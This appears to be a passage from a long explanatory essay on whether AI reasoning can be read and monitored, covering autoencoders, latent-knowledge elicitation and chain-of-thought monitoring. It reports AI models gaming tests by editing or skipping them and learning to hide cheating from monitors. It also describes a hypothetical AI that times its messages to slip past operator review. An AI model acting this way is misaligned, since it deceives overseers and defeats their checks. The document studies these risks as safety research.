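NLAs also require a lot of computation. The reinforcement learning stage of training one for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. The trained NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so covering a 10,000-token transcript at a single layer takes about five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider full coverage of much longer transcripts impractical.

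### An autoencoder that began with false descriptions

If the verbalizer learns its style from Claude's guesses, its later claims may come more from those guesses than from the activations. In the summer of 2026, researchers on a training programme tested this by altering the guesses. They used Anthropic's code and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024, with a fifth of the training documents Anthropic had used. Their version with unaltered guesses reached an FVE of 0.70.

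Researchers first added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every guess. The verbalizer learned to repeat it, but fewer than 100 rounds of reinforcement learning removed it completely. The sentence took up space in a text of limited length and, because it was always the same, didn't help distinguish one activation from another.

Next, they had Claude work a love of Carthage into the guesses themselves, for instance by comparing a list to the city's "legendary merchant networks". Training removed this nearly as easily, and after 200 rounds only 0.6 per cent of the verbalizer's descriptions mentioned Carthage. Both results are mildly encouraging, because they show that training discards opinions in the examples when those opinions don't help identify the activation.

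In one test, the researchers told Claude to make every statement false but related to the passage. For a passage advertising a workshop on Latin American textile pictures, Claude wrote that the craft began in 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages. After the supervised stage, the NLA trained on these falsehoods had an FVE of 0.33, against 0.61 for the comparison NLA. Reinforcement learning then closed almost all of the gap.

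| Starting descriptions | FVE after supervised start | FVE at the end | Plausible claims after supervised start | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's honest guesses | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberate falsehoods | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The researchers measured plausibility by having Claude Opus 4.8 split the descriptions of 1,000 new passages into separate claims and check each against its passage. A claim counted as plausible if it was true of the passage, since nobody knows what is true of the computation. The NLA that started from falsehoods rebuilt activations almost as well as the normal NLA, even though 99.3 per cent of its claims were implausible after training. Training also cut the normal NLA's share of plausible claims by nearly two-thirds.

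The researchers suggest two explanations. One is that a few true details account for most of the reconstruction. Even when told to lie, Claude nearly always quoted the passage's last words correctly, and those words matter a great deal for rebuilding an activation taken there. When the researchers trained an NLA on only the final paragraph of each guess, it reached 0.67. The other is that the falsehoods were systematic. If Claude tells similar lies about similar passages, the reconstructor can learn what each lie implies, just as the household robot's controller could learn that a picture of a cat meant the flour bin.

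A later variation supports the same conclusion. One of the researchers trained an NLA to begin by quoting the last 64 tokens of the passage. It ended up writing loose imitations of the passage, quite unlike the usual descriptions, but still reached 0.67.

Qwen2.5-7B is small and dated, so the results may not carry over to larger models. Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 was much more accurate. Its claims were plausible 64 per cent of the time for themes, 28 per cent for named people and things, and 24 per cent for details. Yet its FVE was 0.61, lower than that of the small model's NLA for which 99.3 per cent of claims were implausible, so reconstruction alone would not identify the more accurate of the two.

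### Why enough information is not a true description

Suppose a witness describes a suspect's red coat and limp well enough for the police to find him, then adds that he was on his way to church. Finding him confirms the coat and the limp but is no evidence of where he was going. Šekrst and Geld similarly distinguish the part of an NLA's text that identifies an activation from the part that characterises what the activation does. In their example, the text describes a state that responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately" as the model deciding to soften bad news. The listed words may be enough to rebuild the activation, in which case a successful reconstruction would not show that the explanation about bad news is correct.

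An NLA attached to the household robot's planner might write "keys, flour bin, owner's coat by the door; tidying up before the owner leaves". The first half could be enough to rebuild the planner's activation almost exactly. If the second half were changed to "keeping the owner at home", the rebuilt activation might hardly change, even though only that half would worry the owner.

Chalnev's results show that a description can be good enough to identify an activation and still get details wrong. Given a description, Chalnev's reconstructor picked out the right activation from a pool of 1,000 in 95.7 per cent of cases. But for a story in which Alice gives away apples, the description had Sarah giving away marbles. For sums with two-digit answers, the verbalizer's text never gave the full answer in 50 attempts. A probe (a simple classifier trained on the activations) could read the first digit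 every time, so the activations held at least part of the answer.

A verbalizer can also make the opposite error, because it is a language model and can reason. If it can tell from an activation that the target is working on a sum, it may do the sum itself and report an answer that the target never reached.

The reconstructor appears to penalise false claims only weakly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims about the input one at a time and found that deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one. The effect was weak, and deleting a false claim on a related subject did more harm than deleting an irrelevant one. This suggests that the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the subject, and that truth helps mainly because true claims tend to be close. When Dingeto replaced 1,517 specific claims from a released NLA with false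 alternatives, only about 2 per cent of the changes noticeably worsened the reconstruction. That figure is a minimum, because the test was not very sensitive.

The loss can also fail to reward true information, as Lek and colleagues prove. NLAs scale every activation to length 1, so the squared error between an activation h and a guess u of the same length is 2 − 2(h·u). If the text leaves several activations possible and their average is μ, the best guess points along μ, and the expected error is

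2 − 2‖μ‖

In a simple example, the planner's activation is equally likely to point north (hide the keys), south (return the keys), east (water the plants) or west (leave the plants dry). With no text, the four directions cancel out, so μ is zero and the error is 2. A text revealing that the decision concerns the keys leaves north and south, which also cancel out, so the error is still 2. A text that narrowed the choice to north or east would cut the error to 0.59, although it also conveys one bit. Training would therefore reward the second text but not the first, even though the owner would want the first.

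Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and rewards text that helps remove the noise. In the example, a noisy hint of north and the text "the keys" are together enough to recover the activation, so the text is rewarded. On three open models, this method reduced the share of unsupported or contradicted claims from 78–84 per cent to 61–73 per cent, while the text kept about the same amount of useful information. This is a worthwhile improvement, but most claims were still unreliable.

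The usual safeguard is to treat the text as a hypothesis and test it another way, for instance by changing the activation and watching what the model does. This worked for the rhyme. Šekrst and Geld point out that such a test is hardest to do for a hidden aim, where the tool is most needed. In the audit, the researchers knew the right answer because they had planted it, but with an ordinary model they would not know what to look for.

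### What a required translation would change

In normal use, an NLA's text isn't fed back into the model, so the model can still carry out a plan that the text omits. An NLA can also lose important information and still get a good FVE score. The NLA for Opus 4.6 fails to recover 39 per cent of the variation in the activations. Claude seems to need the word-like J-space for many kinds of silent reasoning, but J-space accounts for at most a tenth of the variation, so an NLA could lose all of it and still score above 0.6. A yes-or-no signal to start a stored routine would account for far less of the variation, and losing it would make no visible difference to the FVE.

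Developers could instead make the translation a required step. At one layer, they would replace every token's activation with the reconstructor's version, and the higher layers would continue from that. This would be close to what Hoagy proposed in 2022. If the text left something out, the higher layers could not use it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried something similar at a single token. In the rhyme experiment, they also replaced the whole activation at the line break with the one rebuilt from the "mouse" text. Haiku 3.5 then consistently rhymed with "mouse" when they used an NLA for the layer where earlier research had located the plan. The replacement did not change Opus 4.6's rhyme. The researchers suspect that its plan was spread over several tokens, mattered more at another layer or was poorly preserved in translation. In the first two cases, the plan would bypass the translation,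 so a required translation would have to cover every token.

Even then, in a 60-layer model with the translation at layer 40, the last 20 layers could still work something out and act on it before any more text appeared. The translators would also become part of the system, and because the verbalizer is a full language model and the reconstructor is most of one, either could contribute reasoning of its own that the text did not show.

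Translating activations into text and back would take half a million tokens of description for a 1,000-token reply. The model would have to wait for each description before producing its next token, and someone would then have to read all of them. Each description would also be long enough to hide information in.

Sheffield and colleagues' standard would not count this text as readable, because training has rewarded it for encoding activations, not for being true. Training the target to agree with its own translation does not solve the problem either. When Dingeto pushed a small model's activations towards their reconstructions, facts that a probe could previously read disappeared from the activations, while the model predicted text as well as before. Dingeto had more success training the target to keep chosen facts readable by a probe, but this covers only the facts a developer thinks to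 choose, and the model could still do its computation without relying on them.

A more promising option is to use a reconstructor that has never trained with the verbalizer. If it takes words in their ordinary sense, a false description misleads the system's own higher layers, so lying impairs the system's own work. Dingeto tried an independent reconstructor on the private codes. It depended on only 8 to 23 per cent of the coded claims, compared with 53 to 89 per cent for the original, and still used the true ones. But its reconstruction scores were lower by 0.17 to 0.38 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and a system forced to run on its output would have that much less of its own state to work with.

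## What a faithful representation can still leave out

Suppose developers have closed every bypass and removed every hidden channel in the strict household robot. The robot does whatever its drawings show, and its motor controller and its owner both interpret them in the ordinary way. The owner could still look at every drawing and never learn that the robot is trying to keep people at home.

### One drawing, many purposes

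A drawing holds far less information than the internal state behind it, so many different states lead to the same drawing (the compression objection). A robot may pick up the car keys to hand them to the owner, to tidy the hall, to hide them from a burglar or to hide them from the owner. Each time, it starts by crossing the hall and closing its gripper on the keys, so a complete and correct drawing of that minute doesn't show which purpose the robot has.

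Bayes' rule gives the amount the owner can learn:

odds of a bad purpose after the drawing = odds before × P(drawing | bad purpose) / P(drawing | innocent purpose)

If both purposes always lead to the same drawing, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. Suppose one in a thousand trips with the keys is part of a scheme. The drawing of the robot picking them up doesn't change that chance. The next drawing shows the robot carrying them to the kitchen. One innocent trip in ten would also go there, so the chance of a scheme rises to about 1 per cent. The third drawing shows the keys going into the flour bin. If one in a hundred of the remaining innocent trips would end there, perhaps for a child's treasure hunt, the chance rises to about 50 per cent. The owner then has at most a minute to decide.

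A longer drawing would separate the purposes better. A strip covering the whole day might show the owner searching the house and missing a train. But the robot can't predict a day as well as a minute, so a longer drawing would also be wrong more often.

Different goals can produce the same behaviour throughout testing. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, define a training environment as ambiguous between two goals if the same behaviour is best for both in every situation there. For example, a robot that aims at the owner's comfort and one that aims at keeping the owner indoors will both cook dinner and heat the house. They behave differently only when the owner wants to leave. If that never happens in training, a procedure that accepts any sufficiently capable system may produce either robot. A drawing of the next minute forecasts behaviour,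 so faithful drawings of the robot cooking dinner would not show which goal it has, however many there were.

Text can do better, because a sentence can state a purpose outright, but it still has to leave most things out. Bürger and colleagues argue that a chain of thought recording every influence would be a transcript of the entire forward pass, so a useful one has to be an abstraction that gives the key factors. They accept that nobody has defined exactly which factors are key.

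Their experiments with medical diagnoses, in which a patient's sex affected answers without appearing as a reason, also show how hard this sort of omission is to catch. The estimate comes from comparing two success rates:

share of correct answers influenced ≥ (rate with the fact − rate without it) / rate with the fact

If a model is right 50 per cent of the time with the fact in the notes and 40 per cent without it, the fact must have influenced at least a fifth of the correct answers, but the calculation can't identify which ones. Someone reading a single chain of thought can't tell whether it leaves out an influence of this kind. Bürger and colleagues needed up to 2,000 samples per condition to find one.

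They describe how a fact could slightly influence many steps without ever appearing as a step of its own. A robot could favour its owner staying at home in the same way. Whenever two ways of tidying were equally good, it would choose the one that made going out a little harder, such as putting the umbrella in the cellar and the walking shoes on the top shelf. Whether this counts as a plan is debatable, since it need not specify any course of action in advance, but the effect on the owner is the same either way.

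Asking for more text doesn't necessarily help. Models often restate every fact about a patient at the start and then use only a few, so Bürger and colleagues counted a fact as disclosed only if the reasoning used it. Even by this measure, a model that presented every fact as influential would get a perfect score, though its reader couldn't tell which facts mattered.

### Aims that have no picture

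A picture shows a state of the world, but it has no standard way to show "in order to", "unless" or "rather than". A robot's drawing of its owner asleep on the sofa could be a forecast, a goal or something the robot means to prevent.

In 2024, researchers tried to see a network's plans by decoding the states it was considering. They guessed that a network would represent an imagined state in the same format as the state it receives as input. If so, a decoder trained to rebuild the input from an early layer could also rebuild imagined states from later layers.

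The researchers began with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. The network received a starting grid and had to predict how many cells would be alive two to four steps later. The decoder had never trained on the intermediate grids, but its pictures of them matched the true ones well, with average correlations of 0.73 to 0.93 depending on the set-up. The researchers had made this easier by also training part of the network to count the cells in the first grid, which encouraged it to use the same format throughout. The network had no choices to make, so it was simulating rather than planning.

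The chess test was harder. The researchers applied the decoder to the middle layers of a finished AlphaZero-type network. The pictures mostly looked like the current position with pieces added or removed at random. Some layers gave legal queen moves, but not consistently. The experiment couldn't show whether the network was not searching ahead or the decoder had missed the search.

The researchers' explanation is that networks probably plan with coarser ideas than they use for their inputs. Someone planning their day thinks "make breakfast" without picturing the position of each egg. A chess network might likewise represent an attack on the king's side without specifying where every piece is.

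Work on another chess network suggests that a plan can be present in a form such a decoder would miss. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies Leela, whose 15 layers keep a separate set of activations for each square. The researchers used 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves but a weaker version of it does not. For each puzzle, they replaced Leela's activations, one square at a time, with those from a slightly altered position. Doing this at the destination square of Leela's second move (the third move, counting the opponent's reply) reduced the odds of the correct first move by enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Replacing the activations at most other squares had far less effect. A simple probe for moves instead of whole boards identified the best third move 92 per cent of the time.

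This shows that failing to find a plan with one format is weak evidence that a network has none. It doesn't prove that the network in the decoding experiment was planning, because Leela is a different network.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, followed Leela's look-ahead to the seventh move, where the probe's accuracy was low but still better than on a random network. Cruz also found that Leela considers more than one line of play, and that interfering with the squares of one line often made it choose the other.

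A required drawing would show only the line the planner chose, but rejected options can reveal a purpose better than the chosen one. If the household robot's planner compared the flour bin with the owner's hand, and scored the hand lower because the owner would then drive away, that comparison would reveal the scheme. The motor controller has no use for the comparison, so nothing in the design requires the drawing to include it.

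*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that habits from training, called *learned priors*, can override Leela's look-ahead. A probe could therefore correctly decode a plan from inside the network while the network did something else. A required drawing avoids this problem because the controller has only the drawing to follow.

### The diamond in the vault

In the cases so far, a few extra words could supply the information the owner lacked. Sometimes there may be no such words, or no way to tell whether the system is using them to report what it has worked out. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an imaginary vault.

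An AI system guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. A learned predictor takes the camera feed and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show. People approve the actions if the predicted video looks good. This is very close to a robot that plans in video. Even if the predicted video is perfectly accurate, people could approve actions that lose the diamond, because some series of actions are too complicated for them to follow. The actions might swap the diamond for a fake or put a picture of it in front of the lens, and the predictor would correctly forecast a video that appears to show the diamond on its pedestal.

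To get that forecast right, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its internal state. A reporter that answers questions from this state could reveal the tampering, but people can train one only on cases where they are sure of the answer. In those cases, a direct translator and a human simulator give the same answers, so training does not favour the honest translator. If people mislabel some cases, the dishonest simulator scores better because it copies their mistakes.

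How hard the translation is depends on the predictor's concepts. If the predictor tracks what occupies each point in space, finding the diamond is easy. A question about one person's wishes is much harder to answer if the predictor forecasts a society's behaviour from principles that never refer to individual people. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messy mismatches, where people would not recognise the system's concepts as concepts at all.

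"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" considers ways to rule out a dishonest reporter, which says what a person watching the video would believe instead of what the predictor knows. Each way penalises some feature of the reporter's computation, and the paper gives a counterexample to each. The first penalises complexity, because the dishonest reporter has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. But if the predictor is large enough, translating its knowledge honestly is even more complicated. Another penalises reliance on the predictor's last steps, because the predictor represents the theft of a diamond before it finishes generating the video. This fails if a robber disables the camera first and steals the diamond later. What people will believe is then settled before the theft, so the dishonest reporter can answer sooner than the honest one.

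The household robot may have a concept that no ordinary word matches. If its rewards came from completing tasks, it might represent something like "conditions under which requests keep coming", which would cover an owner at home, visiting children and a spilled drink. The planner could choose each drawing because it fits this concept, and the owner would see a series of normal domestic scenes.

### Where work on the vault problem stands

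In 2021, Christiano and colleagues expected that within a year they would either make significant progress on getting AI systems to report their own beliefs or have a clear sense of why the problem is hard. Friedl and colleagues have since proved a limit on one family of solutions. Even if an evaluator marks every answer correctly in training, the resulting system may predict the evaluator's verdict instead of reporting its own beliefs. This can happen if the evaluator would make mistakes in some situation outside training and the training method does not distinguish between systems that perform equally well. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the system can learn, every fully capable system will predict the evaluator's verdict instead of reporting its own beliefs.

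The first result shows only that training may go wrong, and it covers only methods that judge behaviour alone. It does not settle whether methods that look inside the system would work. The proof also assumes that the system and its developers divide the world into the same variables, so it does not cover cases where their variables don't match neatly.

Experiments give some encouragement. *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026) describes a study of "quirky" language models, which researchers trained to make systematic errors in certain contexts, such as when the name Bob appeared. Probes on the middle layers could often still find the right answer. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) reviews similar work and concludes that models often have the relevant knowledge before they reliably express it. These tests use facts that people already have labels for, so they can't show what would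 happen with a concept that has no label.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) comes closer to requiring a representation. Its system must reason about unobserved facts through explicit statements in natural language, and training penalises it for giving those statements inconsistent probabilities. A reader can query the statements, but they cover only what the system can put into words. The paper acknowledges that the wider problem is "not fully resolved" and argues that its safety guarantees do not need a full solution.

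The Alignment Research Center, which published the 2021 report, now hopes to explain mechanically why a network behaves as it does and to use that explanation to predict how it will behave in new situations. In *Returning to ARC*, the center's executive director estimates that it has about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete.

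Not everyone expects the mismatch to be severe. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* argues that efficient concepts reflect the structure of the world, so different minds should arrive at much the same ones. It adds that many parts of a system have to use the same store of concepts, which favours a consistent format, much as Nanda argued about the word-like workspace in Claude. But it says there is less reason to expect plans to have a format that people share. It also concedes that current models are untidy. Researchers who edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome found that it then described the tower as Roman, but didn't mention the tower when asked about Rome.

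Given that argument, we can reasonably expect a reader to recognise the keys, the door and the owner in a robot's internal state, but we can be much less confident that the reader will recognise what the robot intends to do with them.

### Harm that nobody planned

A representation can contain every step of a plan and every reason for it without showing the harm the plan would cause, as in the example of the asthma inhaler in the high cupboard. Critics raised the general objection in the comments on Lanham's proposal to supervise written reasoning, and *Oversight Misses 100% of Thoughts The AI Does Not Think* (johnswentworth, 2022) developed it.

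The example there is the Hawaii chaff flower, which died out because people built things where it grew. They had no strategy for killing it and probably gave it little thought. An inspector reading the builders' plans would have found concrete and drainage, and could have raised the alarm only by knowing about the flower and working out what the building would do to it. Similarly, an AI system with large projects could destroy people as a side effect, without having any thoughts about them that an overseer could catch.

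Lanham replied that the proposal targets reasoning people would disapprove of, and that this failure involves no such reasoning. Lanham also suggested having several models read the text for harmful side effects.

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, thought the scenario much less likely than deliberate deception. He argued that people will resist losing control and watch for signs of it, so a system that takes control anyway has most likely thought about what they will notice. Rohin Shah argued similarly that a system on hardware people can switch off has to avoid many easy plans, such as asking openly for more resources, because they would expose it, so something in the system or its training must have ruled those plans out. johnswentworth answered that a system far more capable than people might not need to take their resistance into account.

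Shlegeris and Shah's reply is convincing for damage that people would resist, but weaker for damage that nobody resists because nobody has noticed it. For example, the owner doesn't object to the inhaler's new place until the inhaler is out of reach.

Shlegeris proposed asking the system whether people would be happy with the result of its plan. johnswentworth objected that nobody has a reliable way to make the answer depend on what the system has worked out, which is the vault problem again. johnswentworth also objected that people may approve of an outcome only because they have missed its worst effects, so they need to know which effects to ask about. Another commenter suggested rewarding a system for criticisms that convince people they would regret a plan. This could reveal consequences nobody had asked about, but it would also encourage persuasive criticisms of good plans.

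In a reply, leogao distinguished between harm a system intends, harm it foresees but doesn't care about, and harm it fails to foresee. An honest account of everything the system had worked out would expose the first two. To find the third, the reader would have to predict consequences that the system didn't.

### Deception made of innocent steps

Even a deliberate evasion may contain no single step that looks suspicious. On the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that describes its situation with a set of parameters, applies a measure of efficiency and takes whichever action scores highest. They point out that this action could involve cheating the operators without the system ever thinking the words "lie" or "cheat".

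In a thought experiment from 2023, an AI designs biology experiments and sends instructions to a laboratory that people run. Its developers have trained it to shut down any thought that leads towards deception. Longer instructions cause longer delays because the operators stop to review them. The AI can't think about the review, so it treats the delay as an unexplained obstacle and estimates a small chance that a very long message would lock up the laboratory for 200 years.

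The AI looks for patterns and finds that delays grow with the length and novelty of a message, and seem to vary with who is on duty. When it tries to pursue this, its thoughts keep stalling because they come too close to the forbidden subject. A general routine for stalled problems then translates the situation into an abstract network of points and weighted links, a format the AI also uses for strategy games and for routing data. The operators become points, and their tendency to check carefully becomes a weight. A search of the network finds a solution, which is to wait for a particular weekday and send the long message after a dozen or so short ones.

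The AI has evaded review. Looking for patterns, restating a problem and searching for an easy route are all useful skills, and training it to avoid them would make it much less capable. The story's conclusion is that deceptiveness isn't a property of individual thoughts. Getting round the operators would still help the AI, and a system that is good at finding useful facts may discover this in a way its developers didn't block.

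The author calls the story fanciful. An early reader asked why a blocked system would use something as exotic as a graph search when more mundane workarounds would surely be easier to find. That is a fair criticism of the details, but a mundane workaround would support the conclusion just as well.

Requiring the system to represent its steps in text would change the story more than this criticism does. In the story, the developers block certain thoughts, and nobody reads the whole chain. If the system had to write out every step, the text would include the translation, with a line stating which point stood for which operator. Someone who read that line together with the solution could see what the schedule was for, but someone who checked each step separately would probably approve them all.

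The household robot might try to reduce interruptions to its work. It could note that interruptions follow the opening of the front door, that the door opens more often when certain objects lie beside it, and that people rarely retrieve objects from the flour bin. Each note would be accurate and dull. The owner would have to put them together, perhaps over several days, to see that they amount to a plan to hide the keys.

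### What tests of readers have found

Because of these gaps, the reader has to connect steps, infer purposes and foresee consequences. OpenAI's tests of how well AI readers interpret chains of thought are the broadest so far. They use 24 environments, which cover the three kinds of test already described, and OpenAI groups these into 13 evaluations.

In almost every setting, a reader who saw the chain of thought did much better than one who saw only the actions and final answers. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. The weakest results included very low monitorability on Scruples, a test of whether a model's reasoning shows that it is telling users what they want to hear. These results date from December 2025 and predate the models whose written reasoning has become shorter and less informative.

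Length is not the whole explanation. Engels and colleagues ran the public part of the suite on DiffusionGemma and found it about as monitorable as the matching Gemma model, although it wrote less in every evaluation. On the one public test of a property of the output, DiffusionGemma never misbehaved, so there was nothing for a reader to detect.

OpenAI also tried asking models follow-up questions, such as whether they had meaningfully used a hint. This helped, especially when their original reasoning was short, but mostly because of the reasoning the models wrote before replying. The replies alone were much less useful. For the household robot, this would mean asking the planner what the keys are for and then reading its reasoning instead of relying on its answer.

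Each evaluation tests for one property that the experimenters chose in advance. A reader who knows to look for a hint, or for code that cheats its tests, has a much easier job than one who must notice that three remarks about a hallway together form a plan.

### Too much to read

Longer reasoning gives a reader more evidence but also more to read. The household robot makes 1,440 drawings a day. Suppose a program that reads them catches 90 per cent of dangerous drawings and clears 99 per cent of innocent ones. Its monitorability score, the product of the two rates, would be an excellent 0.89. But if the robot makes one dangerous drawing a year, the program will raise more than 5,000 false alarms a year, about 14 a day. Because only about one alarm in 5,800 will be real, the owner will stop checking them long before the dangerous drawing appears.

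Reading many drawings together would cut the false alarms, because a scheme leaves traces in several of them. The reader would also have to follow a long and varied record, which in practice means using another AI system. OpenAI found that larger models were generally better readers, and that letting them reason for longer helped more when they could see the chain of thought than when they saw only actions. Bürger and colleagues' AI judge agreed with people on 93 to 95 per cent of 498 labels, but it had a fixed list of facts to look for and no reason to mislead anyone.

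In *Why not just read the AI's thoughts?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AI readers can close the gap. They argue that if skilled researchers can't tell what a system is thinking, a weak AI will probably struggle too, and an AI that can tell is likely to be dangerous itself. The difficulty is real, but a weaker reader can still help. A required representation is meant to make reading easier than thinking, so the reader can check whether a stated plan involves hiding keys even if it couldn't have invented the plan. This helps less the more a plan depends on consequences the reader can't foresee.

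*Returning to ARC* identifies a further problem with capable readers. People may be unable to tell whether an AI assistant has found a real threat or raised a false alarm. An owner who can't follow three days of drawings can't check a program's claim to have found a scheme in them, so deciding whether to trust the robot requires deciding whether to trust the program.

### What a warning is worth

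Yudkowsky and Soares have a more basic objection, which would apply even if an AI's thoughts could be read perfectly. They write that reading them is "helpful, but it’s not a solution." An alarm shows that a system has reached a dangerous conclusion, but not how to build one that wouldn't. If subverting its operators really would help the system achieve its goals, equally capable systems will tend to discover this too. Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that companies would stop when the alarm went off.

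The owner who sees the keys on their way to the flour bin can still save them by pressing the stop button, even if the robot would try again tomorrow. The conclusion drawn from the five premises is only that the reader will notice a dangerous plan in time to prevent it, which the reader can do without correcting the robot's aims.

A warning can also change what people do. Shlegeris expected companies and governments to be far more willing to slow down if a system told them outright that it would disempower them. A plan found in a representation the system must use to act might persuade more people than an answer to a question, because it would be harder to dismiss as text the model had just learned to produce.

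*Returning to ARC* takes a position between the two. It values detecting misalignment because this could motivate further work or provide a basis for regulation, but warns that developers may have no good response and that delaying dangerous systems for long would be very difficult. It expects a delay to last months or years rather than decades. The value of a warning therefore depends partly on how early it comes, and a representation that shows only the next minute leaves its reader very little time to act.

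## Whether the representation stays readable under training and competition

The stability premise requires next year's drawings to be as easy to read as this year's. Otherwise, the robot's owner cannot act on a warning. Whether written reasoning stays readable depends on what training rewards and on what developers would gain by doing without the text.

### Why written reasoning starts out readable

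A language model first learns to predict text that people wrote, so when it begins to reason in writing, it uses words much as people do. Reinforcement learning then makes chains of thought more or less common according to the results they lead to. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025), explain why the useful ones tend to be readable. Suppose a model has to make a program pass its tests, and can either repair the program or skip the tests. If it first writes that the job looks hard and that it will try skipping some tests, then skipping becomes the likelier continuation:

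P(skip | stated intention to skip) > P(repair | stated intention to skip)

In human writing, people usually do what they have just said they will do. Stating an intention therefore helps the model carry it out, and if skipping tests earns a reward, training reinforces both the stated intention to skip them and the act itself.

That process doesn't reward clarity for its own sake. Baker and colleagues accept that with enough reinforcement learning, a model could develop a language that no monitor can read. The human text that models imitate is also changing. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* points out that it may now include many examples of AI companies reading chains of thought, and that a model could learn from them that people read its own reasoning.

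### Rewards for results, brevity and clean reasoning

Three kinds of training signal affect the text differently. In simplified form, a developer might use

reward = result − a × length − b × flag

where result is 1 if the program passes its tests and 0 if it fails, length is the number of tokens in the chain of thought, and flag is 1 if a monitor objects to what the chain of thought says. The developer chooses a and b.

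If both are zero, the reward depends only on the result. The model gets the same reward whether or not its chain of thought mentions that it cheated, so it gains nothing by leaving that out.

If a is above zero, the formula penalises every token, so a token raises the score only if it improves the results by more than its penalty. A remark such as "the user would not want this" is penalised as much as a line of working, and training will tend to remove it unless it improves the answer. The model can also raise its score by moving steps into its activations, which the formula does not penalise. Baker and colleagues named this risk in 2025 but had not yet seen it cause a problem.

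If b is above zero, the reward depends on what the text says. Suppose an honest repair passes the tests three times in ten, cheating always passes, and b is 1. Ignoring length, the average rewards are:

| What the model does | Results only | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts an honest repair | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Cheats and writes that it is cheating | 1 | 0 |
| Cheats without writing so | 1 | 1 |

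A model that has always cheated openly will seldom try cheating without saying so at first. The penalty therefore makes honest repairs more common early on, since they now earn more reward than open cheating. But cheating without saying so earns the most, and it will become the most common behaviour if training continues for long enough after the model first happens to try it.

### OpenAI's experiment with penalties

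Baker and colleagues first showed how useful a model's reasoning can be for catching cheating when training has not penalised that reasoning. While OpenAI was training a model from the same family as its o1 and o3-mini, the model found two ways to pass coding tests without doing the work: ending the test program early and making it skip tests. A monitor built from GPT-4o, a weaker model, caught 95 per cent of these cheats when it could read both the chain of thought and the model's actions, and 60 per cent when it could read only the actions. Its alarms were only slightly less accurate when it read the reasoning, with 77 per cent matching one of the two known cheats, compared with 81 per cent when it saw only actions. Some of the other alarms may have been for different kinds of cheating.

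The researchers then tested the penalty on a less advanced model. Each task was a small body of code with some failing tests. The instructions told the model not to edit the tests, but it could. The researchers counted a solution as cheating if it passed every test but failed at least one after they reversed the model's edits to the tests. This time the monitor read only the chain of thought. When training rewarded only results, the model cheated more and more, but it did so openly in its chain of thought, so by halfway through training the monitor caught almost every case.

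In the second version, the model earned its reward only if the tests passed and the monitor flagged nothing. It produced more honest solutions than before and cheated less, but it still cheated at a significant rate, and the share of cheating that the monitor caught fell to nearly zero. In one example, the chain of thought goes through sensible strategies and lists files to look at, but the model then edits a test so that it always passes.

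The penalty helped for a while. Baker and colleagues compared a model trained with it to one trained without it. For the second model, they used the monitor only after training, rejecting flagged answers until the model produced an acceptable one or had tried 32 times. Early on, the model trained with the penalty gave more honest solutions and cheated no more often. About a quarter of the way through training, its rate of accepted cheating began to climb quickly, while the other model's stayed low. Developers could stop before that point if they had an independent way to count cheats, as the researchers did in this artificial setting. In ordinary training they often won't have one, which is why they want a monitor.

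These were simple cheats, and a monitor that also saw the model's actions could have noticed an edited test. A more complicated cheat might require the model to write out its reasoning, but this is less of a protection now than in 2025 because models can do far more without writing. Instead of omitting its reasoning, a model penalised for certain wording can also learn to express it in other words, as Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025) found in *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*.

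The result does not apply directly to a required representation. The model in the experiment could edit a test without writing that it would, whereas the strict household robot can't put the keys in the flour bin without drawing it, provided its controller was trained separately on ordinary pictures. Penalising such drawings would end that scheme but still reward any scheme whose drawings the monitor accepts, such as dropping the keys into the pocket of a coat that is going to the cleaner's. Each round of training would favour schemes that the monitor fails to recognise, so the penalty would make the adequate-reader premise increasingly important. If the controller trained alongside the planner, the two could also develop a private code.

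### Pressure that nobody intends

Developers can select for hidden reasoning without scoring the reasoning itself. OpenAI used its monitor's alarms to decide which faults in its training tasks to fix first. Suppose a monitor catches 95 of every 100 cheats, and developers fix only the faults that allowed those 95. Training then continues to reward the five that the monitor misses. Baker and colleagues found no evidence of this effect in practice but said it needed study.

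A company that shows users the chain of thought also has a reason to train it to look harmless, because what users see has to comply with the company's rules. Even a summary can put pressure on the reasoning if it influences which of two answers users prefer and the company trains on those preferences. Training on final answers can also change the reasoning, because the same weights produce both. Baker and colleagues suggest leaving the reasoning alone and having a separate model write a summary for users.

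According to Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI hid the reasoning of o1-preview, its first such product, mainly to protect that reasoning from this kind of pressure and secondarily to stop competitors from training models on it. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist and co-wrote Baker and colleagues' paper.

### Penalties on internal read-outs

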